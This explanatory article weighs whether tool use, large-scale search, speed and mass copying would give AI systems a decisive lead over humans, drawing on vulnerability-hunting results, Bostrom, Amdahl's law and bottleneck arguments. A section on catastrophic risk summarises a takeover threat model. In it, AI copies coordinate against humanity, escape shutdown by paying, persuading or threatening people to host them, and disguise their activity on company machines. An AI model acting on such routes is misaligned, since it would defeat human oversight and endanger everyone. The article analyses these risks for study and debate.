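# How tool use, large-scale search and speed could put AI systems ahead of humans

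## What tool use, search and speed mean, and which humans AI is compared with

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can beat people at a task without understanding the task any better than they do. It may use software they lack (tool use), try a thousand answers where they try three (search), or finish sooner (speed). Researchers disagree about how large a lead these advantages would give an AI system that was otherwise no wiser than a capable person.

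### One task: finding a flaw in an operating system

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for being hard to break into. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, and let it work on its own. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws and runs the program to test them. It then reports either no bug or a bug with a demonstration attack. A thousand attempts cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old error that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over the internet's standard connection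 protocol. The attacker triggers it by making one number count as both lower than one value and higher than a second, larger value, which is possible because the arithmetic can overflow.

The *model* is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input into an output. An *agent* is a model in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In a *tool call*, the model asks an outside program to do something and then reads the output. The program may be a calculator, a search engine or, in the OpenBSD case, a debugger. Tools helped with OpenBSD because the model could run the code to check whether a bug it suspected from reading the code was real.

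*Search* means generating many candidate moves, plans or answers, scoring them and keeping the best. The thousand attempts were a search. Anthropic's team gave each agent a different file so that the copies would not report the same bug hundreds of times. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the team started with the highest-rated files. Another agent then read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

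Search works only with a *checker*, which is any way to tell whether a candidate answer is right, such as a test suite, the rules of a game or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these have an excellent checker, Address Sanitizer, which flags improper use of memory while a program runs. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were real.

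With a good checker, an agent that rarely succeeds can become likely to succeed at least once if it tries enough times. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, which is a good reason to spread the copies over different files. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so anyone who wants to repeat the result has to budget for the whole search.

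Speed can mean two things. *Serial speed* is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step has to wait for the one before. *Throughput* is the total work done per hour, including work done in parallel. If one attempt takes an hour, a thousand attempts take about six weeks in a row, or an hour on a thousand machines at once. Extra machines can't cut that hour to a minute, because the agent can't read a debugger's output until the debugger has run. Shortening a single attempt that much takes faster chips or faster tools. The two kinds of speed can look alike to the user. For example, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning.

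Much of the above falls under *test-time compute*, which is computation spent on a single problem after training has ended. It can go into one long line of reasoning or into many short ones in parallel. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the first depth and the second breadth. They expect more hardware to help with both, though perhaps with diminishing returns.

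### The same model, better equipped

Nothing in that account changed the model. Anthropic could have given it another debugger, ten thousand attempts or faster chips without changing any of its weights. So it makes sense to ask about tools, search and speed separately from how good models will get.

A model can already do some work without tools or an agent loop. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using o3, an older OpenAI model, this way to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

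Researchers can also keep the tools the same and change the model. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by searching more, provided that its chance of success on each try is not zero. Here, Opus 4.6 would have needed roughly ninety times as many attempts to reach 181 successes, though the models were only a generation apart.

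In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way of testing AI systems against people. They recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often do not disclose what is inside a product, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the model alone is a poor guide to how the product will perform. They acknowledge that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also doubt that response speed is purely a mental ability, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it because an agent that takes six hours to book a flight is not much use.

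There is a little statistical evidence that these abilities vary separately. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether models that score well on one test also score well on others. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation across four tests. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering arrived, it explained 64%, and a second factor appeared that he associates with depth of search as opposed to breadth of recall. Krakauer says four models are far too few to settle anything, but the change is in the direction one would expect if search were a separate ability.

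### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

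*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the ways of being better to those open to a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. It also uses the task of finding a fact on the internet to show how speed and numbers differ. Someone working at ten times normal speed will find the fact ten times sooner, but ten people at normal speed will find it only a little sooner than one person would, unless they can divide the task cleverly. Numbers help when a job splits into parts, but the people doing them then have to communicate, which takes effort.

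Companies are the familiar case of collective intelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone at once. But according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, no company will ever write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires, and although Einstein came up with general relativity, ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

Serial speed belongs to the first of Bostrom's forms, speed. High throughput and parallel search belong to the collective form, whose nearest equivalent today is an *agent team*, many agents working at once on one project and sharing results. Tools are harder to classify. A calculator makes its user quicker, which looks like speed, but a debugger lets its user learn things that no amount of thinking would reveal, which can look like quality from the outside. Quality itself is what people usually mean when they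 call one mind wiser than another, and the question here is how far a system could get without it. Bostrom would add that any one of the forms could eventually be used to build the others.

### Which humans?

Whether AI exceeds humans depends on which humans it is compared with and what tools they can use. Three human baselines are in common use, and writers often don't state which one they mean.

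The first is one unaided person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the diagnosis of difficult published medical cases among the tasks on which AI has passed the expert baseline. The experts were generalist physicians without access to search. This is a fair test of what doctors know from memory, but a poor test of how they perform in a hospital, where they can look things up or ask a specialist. Psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people, with good reason, because it helps control the experiment, but the comparison is uneven if the AI system keeps its own tools. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same access to outside tools, and they want the people to be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The median of that group is much easier to beat than a specialist.

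The second baseline is one person with software, and the choice of software matters. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas and paid them to study the literature first. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding agent as the AI system, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

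*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks, placed fewer limits on its human participants. Two people attempted each task, with about four hours to work and access to an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 working alone did worse than the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. *AppSci-Bench* therefore compared AI with people who had access to the same AI, and they are harder to beat than people without it.

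The third baseline is an organisation, or at least a team. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) reports a data-science competition in which the best three AI systems working alone, using the tools of early 2026, came 9th, 10th and 11th in a field of 29 teams. Comparisons with whole organisations are rarer because they are expensive. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes an automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user of a machine full control over it, and drafted repairs for them. The computing bill was $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). Nobody gave a human security team the same budget and assignment, so there is no direct comparison.

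Whether AI is ahead of humans can depend on which humans it is compared with, even in a single case. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that one release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Few people could find even one of them unaided, so the model is far ahead of the ordinary person. It is closer to even with the best security researchers in the kinds of flaws it can find. Mozilla saw no type of flaw that people can find and the model cannot, and no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. Mozilla as an organisation already had a team devoted to attacking its own browser, with automated testing tools to help, yet the 271 flaws were still there. The model's contribution was mostly to find more flaws. Mozilla's own staff then fixed them, so the final result came from an organisation that included the AI.

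### How high the bar for superintelligence stands

Definitions of *AGI* and *ASI* also differ in which humans they compare AI with. Genewein and colleagues use *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Other definitions set a higher bar, such as one Krakauer cites that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Genewein and colleagues use *ASI*, artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. This excludes systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, or a system that did nothing but find kernel flaws.

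The proposed bar for ASI is that a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and should do so at least ten times faster. For example, twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years of skilled work over ten years, and the system would have one year to do better.

The comparison is with the experts of 2010 because people become more capable as their technology improves, so a standard of "what humans can do" would keep rising. At the extreme, humans could match any ASI by first building one and then handing it the problem. The date limits only the humans' tools. They have compilers, debuggers and search engines but no modern AI, while the system they compete with may use anything and may itself consist of millions of copies. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test,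 under which a system counts as ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected it partly because it suggests that people would be superfluous, even though someone would still have to decide which results are worth having.

The dispute is over what happens when AI systems with roughly human wisdom get better tools, far more attempts and much faster hardware. One side expects these advantages to multiply into a lead that no person or organisation could close. The other expects a much smaller lead, because people can use most of the same tools and faster thinking does not speed up many of the important steps.

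## The case that these advantages would add up to a large lead

People who expect a large lead usually start from a list of things that computers can do and brains can't. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considers any mind that runs on a computer, including an *upload*, which is a human mind moved into software. He counts something as an advantage if it helps such minds gain more *optimization power*, or overall ability to achieve goals, than people have. That power can come from allies and resources as well as intelligence, so a mind no more intelligent than a person could still be better at achieving its goals.

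Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The newest list, from Genewein and colleagues, has six advantages, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster serial thinking | Faster components, faster signals between them | Faster processing, input and output |
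| Size and memory | More parallel power, more memory | More components, more storage | Larger working memory |
| Copying | Copies that cost only the hardware to run them | Quick and accurate copies | Exact copies, memories included |
| Sharing | Clearer communication, transferable skills | Shared memories | Shared experience and learning |
| Co-operation | Copies without self-interest | Copies with one common goal | Not listed |
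| Redesign | Better algorithms, new mental modules, no boredom | Easy editing, new modules and algorithms | Not listed |
| Other | Freedom from human biases | Reliability, no fatigue, more sensors | Moving from one computer to another |

Speed, memory, copying and sharing are on all three lists, and a mind could have them without any better way of thinking. Redesign, however, requires understanding a mind well enough to improve it. Sotala accepts that most of the advantages he lists, apart from hardware and copying, would shrink if minds turned out to be hard to modify.

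Even a small difference in speed matters over time. A mind that runs 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of thinking every year.

Copying an AI system saves the decades it takes to raise and train a person. Bostrom points out that a copied program starts with everything the original learned, whereas a child inherits none of its parents' knowledge. He imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each gets whatever the others learned in that time. Genewein and colleagues add that identical networks could pool the adjustments that training makes to their weights. But they warn that a recording of someone else's experience isn't always enough to learn how to act.

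Sotala estimated that a single mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. He assumed that it could take over as many machines as the best malware authors of 2012, that each machine was a hundred times more powerful than in 2012, and that one mind needed 10^13 operations a second. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, the figure Erdil (2024) uses for a human brain in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the same calculation gives 120 copies.

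A *mental module* is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Seeing takes far more computation than geometry homework, but it feels easier to people because the brain has dedicated machinery for it that works without conscious effort. Bostrom argues that a mind with equally specialised machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a big advantage over people, who have to use slower, general-purpose thinking for these tasks. Sotala discusses a proposed "codic cortex" that would perceive software as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. It would recognise two differently written programs as the same program, much as people recognise a blue object as blue under yellow light. The nearest thing today is a program that a model writes for its own use and runs through a tool call, though the model still has to select it and process the output.

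Genewein and colleagues leave out modules, but they say outright that the gap will widen, which the older lists only imply. Faster computers help people too, by processing more data for them, but they also give an AI system faster thinking and more memory. Genewein and colleagues also mention disadvantages for AI. Brains may be more energy-efficient, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need to form them.

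### Neurons at 200 hertz and processors at 2 gigahertz

Bostrom's list begins with hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. In under a second, the brain can therefore take no more than about a hundred steps in a row, so it has to do many things at once.

How fast an AI system could think compared with a person depends on how many steps a thought takes in each, as well as how fast those steps are. A computer's clock cycles are ten million times faster than a neuron's firings. If a thought takes *s* firings in a row in a brain and *c* clock cycles in a row in a computer, the computer thinks 10,000,000 × *s*/*c* times as fast as the brain. Nobody knows *s*, and *c* is very large for language models, so the difference in step speed doesn't show that an AI system could think ten million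 times faster than a person.

Erdil roughly estimates how long a language model takes to write each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. Each token passes through about 100 layers, and each layer requires at least two large multiplications that have to happen in order. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, so 200 of them take 20 milliseconds. At that rate, the model can write 50 tokens a second in a single sequence. On a chip that runs at 1 GHz, each token takes 20 million clock cycles, and a neuron could fire four times in the same period.

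The size of the remaining speed lead depends on the task and on how human speed is measured. One estimate in the discussion under Erdil's post is that a model generating 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, while a fast typist writes perhaps one. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, and by that standard the same model is only about three times faster than a person. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do.

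Using more chips for one chain of thought helps only up to a point. In a later paper, *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Erdil models what happens when *N* chips share the work. In a simple version, the time per token is

*a*(√*N* − 1) + *b*/*N*

where *b* is the time one chip would need to read the whole model from its memory, and *a* reflects the delay when chips combine their results. More chips shrink the second term but increase the first, so beyond some number each extra chip slows the model down, whatever the budget. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, a fuller version of the calculation puts the best number at 24 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which gives about 150 tokens a second. With chips two generations older, the maximum was 105. Throughput has no such ceiling, because extra chips can always run extra copies.

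Part of the hardware argument still holds, because Erdil's figures describe particular chips and models, while Bostrom was writing about what machines could eventually do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a more careful version of the argument. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if reproducing one firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a rough bound on what is physically possible, not as a forecast. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how much computation goes into whether a neuron fires. Their figure also leaves out the time needed to move data between chips, which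 Erdil found to be the main obstacle.

How close real machines could get to such speeds depends on money and design. A hardware engineer who replied to Erdil's post estimated that a chip with its own circuit for every connection in a network could run a million times faster than a brain. For GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, such a chip would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an ordinary one. Erdil called the idea speculative, partly because signals need time to cross so much silicon. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern (2025) lists cheaper ways to gain speed, such as shorter reasoning, smaller models and chips with one model wired in. He would not be surprised if a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on fast hardware could eventually take ten milliseconds.

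The full ten-million-fold ratio still matters for tool use. When an AI system runs a program it has written, that part of the job happens at the processor's speed, however slowly the system wrote the program. People can do this too, but they take longer to write the program and read its output.

### A thousand copies at fifty times human speed

The gains from speed and copying multiply. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system that works as well as a skilled professional, each at 50 times human speed. In one hour they do 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 person-hours of work. At 2,000 hours to a working year, that is 25 years of one person's work.

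If they run day and night for a year, they do 438 million person-hours of work, or about 219,000 working years. Counting only hours, that meets the 200,000 person-years in Genewein and colleagues' proposed threshold for superintelligence.

Fifty thousand copies at human speed would also do 50,000 person-hours of work in an hour, but they could not replace the thousand fast copies on every job. If a problem takes 50 hours of thought at human speed and each step depends on the one before, a fast copy solves it in an hour, while the slow copies need the full 50 hours, however many there are.

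These figures assume that each copy's work is as good as a professional's, that a thousand workers can divide the job between them, and that no copy ever has to wait. The same conditions applied to Steinhardt's forecast of what language models could do in 2030. He advised thinking of such a model as a "sped-up worker" with unusual strengths and weaknesses, rather than as a sped-up human. He also expected it to go wrong after several days' worth of work unless someone corrected it. The faster the copies work, the sooner they would need correcting. If each of the thousand copies needed help after every three eight-hour days' worth of work, it would need help about every half hour, and the people in charge would get about 2,000 requests an hour.

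Dividing work among a thousand copies is much easier when each reads a different file than when they all have to agree on one design. Even brief waits can greatly reduce the gain from faster thinking. A person who thinks for an hour and then runs a ten-minute test takes 70 minutes. A copy that thinks 50 times faster needs only 72 seconds to think but the same ten minutes to test, so it is only about six times faster overall. Amdahl's law describes this effect in general.

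### From many human-level systems to a superintelligence

A thousand copies may be a low estimate. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run many copies. In *Human-level is not the limit*, AISafety.info contrasts this with science fiction, where an inventor who designs a robot has only one.

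Steinhardt estimated that the computation used to train a model in 2030 would be enough for it to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million years. He expected the model to run at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies could finish this work in 2.4 months. That would take more hardware than he assumed for training. The training hardware could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, which would need a little over a year for the same work. He also thought the model could reach 125 times human speed if its owner paid five times as much for each unit of computation. Erdil's later model counts against that last estimate because it finds that delays between chips undermine the tradeoff between cost and speed that Steinhardt relied on, so the case for many copies is stronger than the case for very fast ones.

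The number of AI copies could also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computation by about ten each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to replace each copy running today with more copies than there are people. They caution that more capable systems may each need much more computation, so fewer could run. Search also uses the same hardware, and a chip that is trying more answers to one problem can't run another copy on a different problem.

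Proponents argue that so many AI systems would be superintelligent as a group, even if no single one was. A group of AI copies could be larger and faster than any human organisation, and its members could share what they learn with almost no effort. AISafety.info compares an advanced AI system to "a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses", and expects AI minds to be better than human ones as well as more numerous. It argues that there is no reason to think human brains are near the limit, because evolution couldn't plan ahead and had to fit the human head through the birth canal.

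The argument doesn't depend on AI systems being supergeniuses. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at human-expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything, though it would fall below their threshold for ASI.

Copying also partly answers the objection that ten thousand average physicists would not add up to Einstein. If one AI system were as good as Einstein, its owner could run ten thousand copies of it. The copies would all tend to miss the same things, though, so they would be less useful than ten thousand different people of equal talent.

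Much then depends on whether copies would work together better than people do. Sotala notes that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups can divert them from their goals. Copies with no self-interest would have less reason to divert a group in this way. The philosopher John Danaher, who assessed Sotala's paper in a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts that it is so simple. He says that whether copies co-operate would depend on their algorithms, and that some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

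### Why numbers and speed matter for catastrophic risk

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without inventing weapons or strategies beyond human understanding. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Many arguments about AI catastrophe involve such inventions, but he asks what would happen if systems with roughly human abilities coordinated against humanity. He sets aside why they would want to.

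Karnofsky's answer rests on the number of copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computation needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow into the billions. Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work is less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, and roughly comparable to the size of the US armed forces. A group that size would still be formidable, but it would need to grow a great deal to outnumber humans.

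Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching computers off, but he expects the systems to find hardware that is safe from shutdown. For example, they could persuade, pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or make a company's machines appear to be doing their normal work. They would not need bodies if they had human allies or could control robots remotely. He also expects warning signs to be of limited use, because people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. He thinks rival AI systems would fail to keep one another in check if they sided with each other against humans. This last argument relies on his starting assumption that AI systems would coordinate, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that they would.

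Speed adds to the danger because institutions react at human speed. Suppose the thousand fast copies from the earlier example started on a harmful plan at six on a Friday evening, and nobody noticed until six on Monday morning. They would have done three million person-hours of work, or 1,500 working years. A single copy could have followed one line of thought for the equivalent of 3,000 human hours. If the plan needed only computers, the copies might finish it before any institution began to respond.

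Gwern points out that speed can substitute for intelligence in a contest, so a fast system may not need to be as clever as its opponents. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape its opponent is starting to make. Viruses have no intelligence, but they often reproduce too fast for their hosts to stop them.

In a 2026 essay described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" with 50 million people appears around 2027, and to consider it as a national security adviser would. He assumes the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries can take, although he believes AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people. Unlike Karnofsky, he also assumes its inhabitants are far more capable than any Nobel Prize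 winner, so his example doesn't show how much numbers and speed would achieve on their own.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a strong lead in only one or two respects could be decisive, and that small advantages compound quickly. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered. Disease and local allies also helped the conquistadors greatly, so the conquest is weak evidence of what better technology and planning can do alone.

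Danaher thinks Sotala's list of advantages makes a reasonably powerful case for what he calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that future AI systems could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans. But he doesn't think the list proves everything people want it to. A common argument for doom uses the thesis as one premise, in the form that an AI system smarter than humans would probably be vastly more powerful than they are. The argument also needs the premise that the system's goals would conflict with human ones, and the list offers no evidence for that. The list also doesn't establish that there would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which each AI system designs a more intelligent successor. That would require AI systems to be better than people at designing AI, and their improvements to keep leading to further improvements.

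## The case that bottlenecks and shared tools would shrink the lead

There are two separate arguments for expecting a much smaller lead. The first is that AI systems may well think faster than people and in far greater numbers, but would lose most of the gain waiting for steps that thinking doesn't speed up. The second is that people would be using AI too, so AI systems would not be competing with unaided people. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. A three-year drug trial takes three years no matter who has the better software, and a company whose staff all use AI might keep up with a fully automated rival even in work that involves no waiting.

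### Amdahl's law

A *bottleneck* is a step that does not speed up when thinking does, and so limits the whole. In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much such steps hold back a computer with many processors, and the arithmetic applies to any job. Suppose a share *f* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

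1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and an AI system thinks 100 times faster than a person, the project goes about 9 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.009)). Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster, because the remaining tenth would still take just as long. The table gives the overall speed-up for a few other cases.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
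|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When half of the work stays slow, thinking 100 times faster speeds up the whole task barely more than thinking 10 times faster. Cutting the slow share from 10% to 1% helps much more. With thinking 100 times faster, it raises the overall speedup from about 9 times to about 50 times.

The formula treats the steps as fixed, so it underestimates the speedup for a system that can think more in order to wait less. In the earlier example of an hour's thought followed by a ten-minute test, a copy that thinks 50 times faster finishes about six times sooner than a person. If the copy could design a five-minute test by thinking three times as much, it would need 3.6 minutes to think and 5 to test. It would then finish about eight times sooner than the person, which is still far short of 50 times.

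*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a more flexible version, an economic model of how much AI could accelerate a field of research, such as cancer treatment or software design. The acceleration depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs (roughly *f*), how productive it is at them (roughly *s*), and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are stronger when progress on fast tasks does less to make up for slow ones.

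### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Amdahl's law puts no limit on *s*. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that an unlimited *s* is realistic when the extra speed comes from extra researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce only one discovery, since a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

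More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible *parallelization technology*, and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. The research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. If a company runs a million AI researchers but its methods can usefully employ only 10,000 on the problem, the other 990,000 add nothing until the methods improve.

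The usual growth models include diminishing returns to research, but they set no upper limit on how fast progress can go. In a model where four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots, whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools can raise the limit, however. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

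AI research has the same problem even though it happens on computers. A company can't try every possible model at once and keep the best. A model with ten trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a device that stored them all would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe. So researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they know how the previous ones turned out. Each experiment also has *serial depth*, meaning it contains a chain of computations in which each has to wait for the one before. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

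Trammell also expects coordination problems. A million AI researchers would have to come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. Copies of today's models tend to miss the same things, and he writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

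- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the limit never matters and progress explodes as in the usual models.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, though it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

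Trammell doesn't say which of these is most likely, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so there is little historical evidence about what happens when researchers are abundant. His model covers only technology. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong about his work, points out that robots that build more robots could produce explosive economic growth by a different route.

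### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

A discovery has no effect on the economy until somebody turns it into a product and other people use it. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that each of these stages has its own speed limit. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

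The best evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. The paper cites about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it could flag patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

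Organisations also take time to reorganise. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI reached people much faster. In August 2024, more than two years ago, 40% of American adults were using it, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

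Learning from experience can be just as slow. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but they took over two decades because no company could let its cars crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same obstacle wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy.

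This argument works much better for predicting economic growth than for predicting who would win a conflict. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic tool before the tool can save anyone, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the hospital's computers can exploit it without approval. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems rent servers and recruit human allies, requires little further adoption. Delays may instead slow the defenders, who have to review and install repairs.

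### Chaos and planning

An AI system that faced no such delays would still have to predict the results of its actions. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even unlimited intelligence would not help much in predicting some systems. These systems are *chaotic*, which means that small uncertainties about their present state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. They say that forecasts more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on a place's usual weather.

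*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simpler case, the path of a pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so an initial uncertainty *u* becomes *u* × 5^*n* after *n* bounces. An uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as a disk in 12 bounces. Somebody who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Predicting each further bounce requires measuring five times more precisely, so measuring a million times more precisely adds about nine bounces. In general, the range of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

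Heninger and Johnson think people may be partly chaotic too, which would make it hard for an AI system to manipulate somebody precisely over a long period. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the whole brain does. Heninger and Johnson also accept that a chaotic system can have predictable averages, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

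The usual reply is that good plans don't need the predictions that chaos rules out. A LessWrong reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation describes a table with nobody playing, so it cannot show how good a player could become. Heninger partly anticipated this, saying that players try to avoid the chaos and improve where the table is more predictable. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argued that a capable system would propose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

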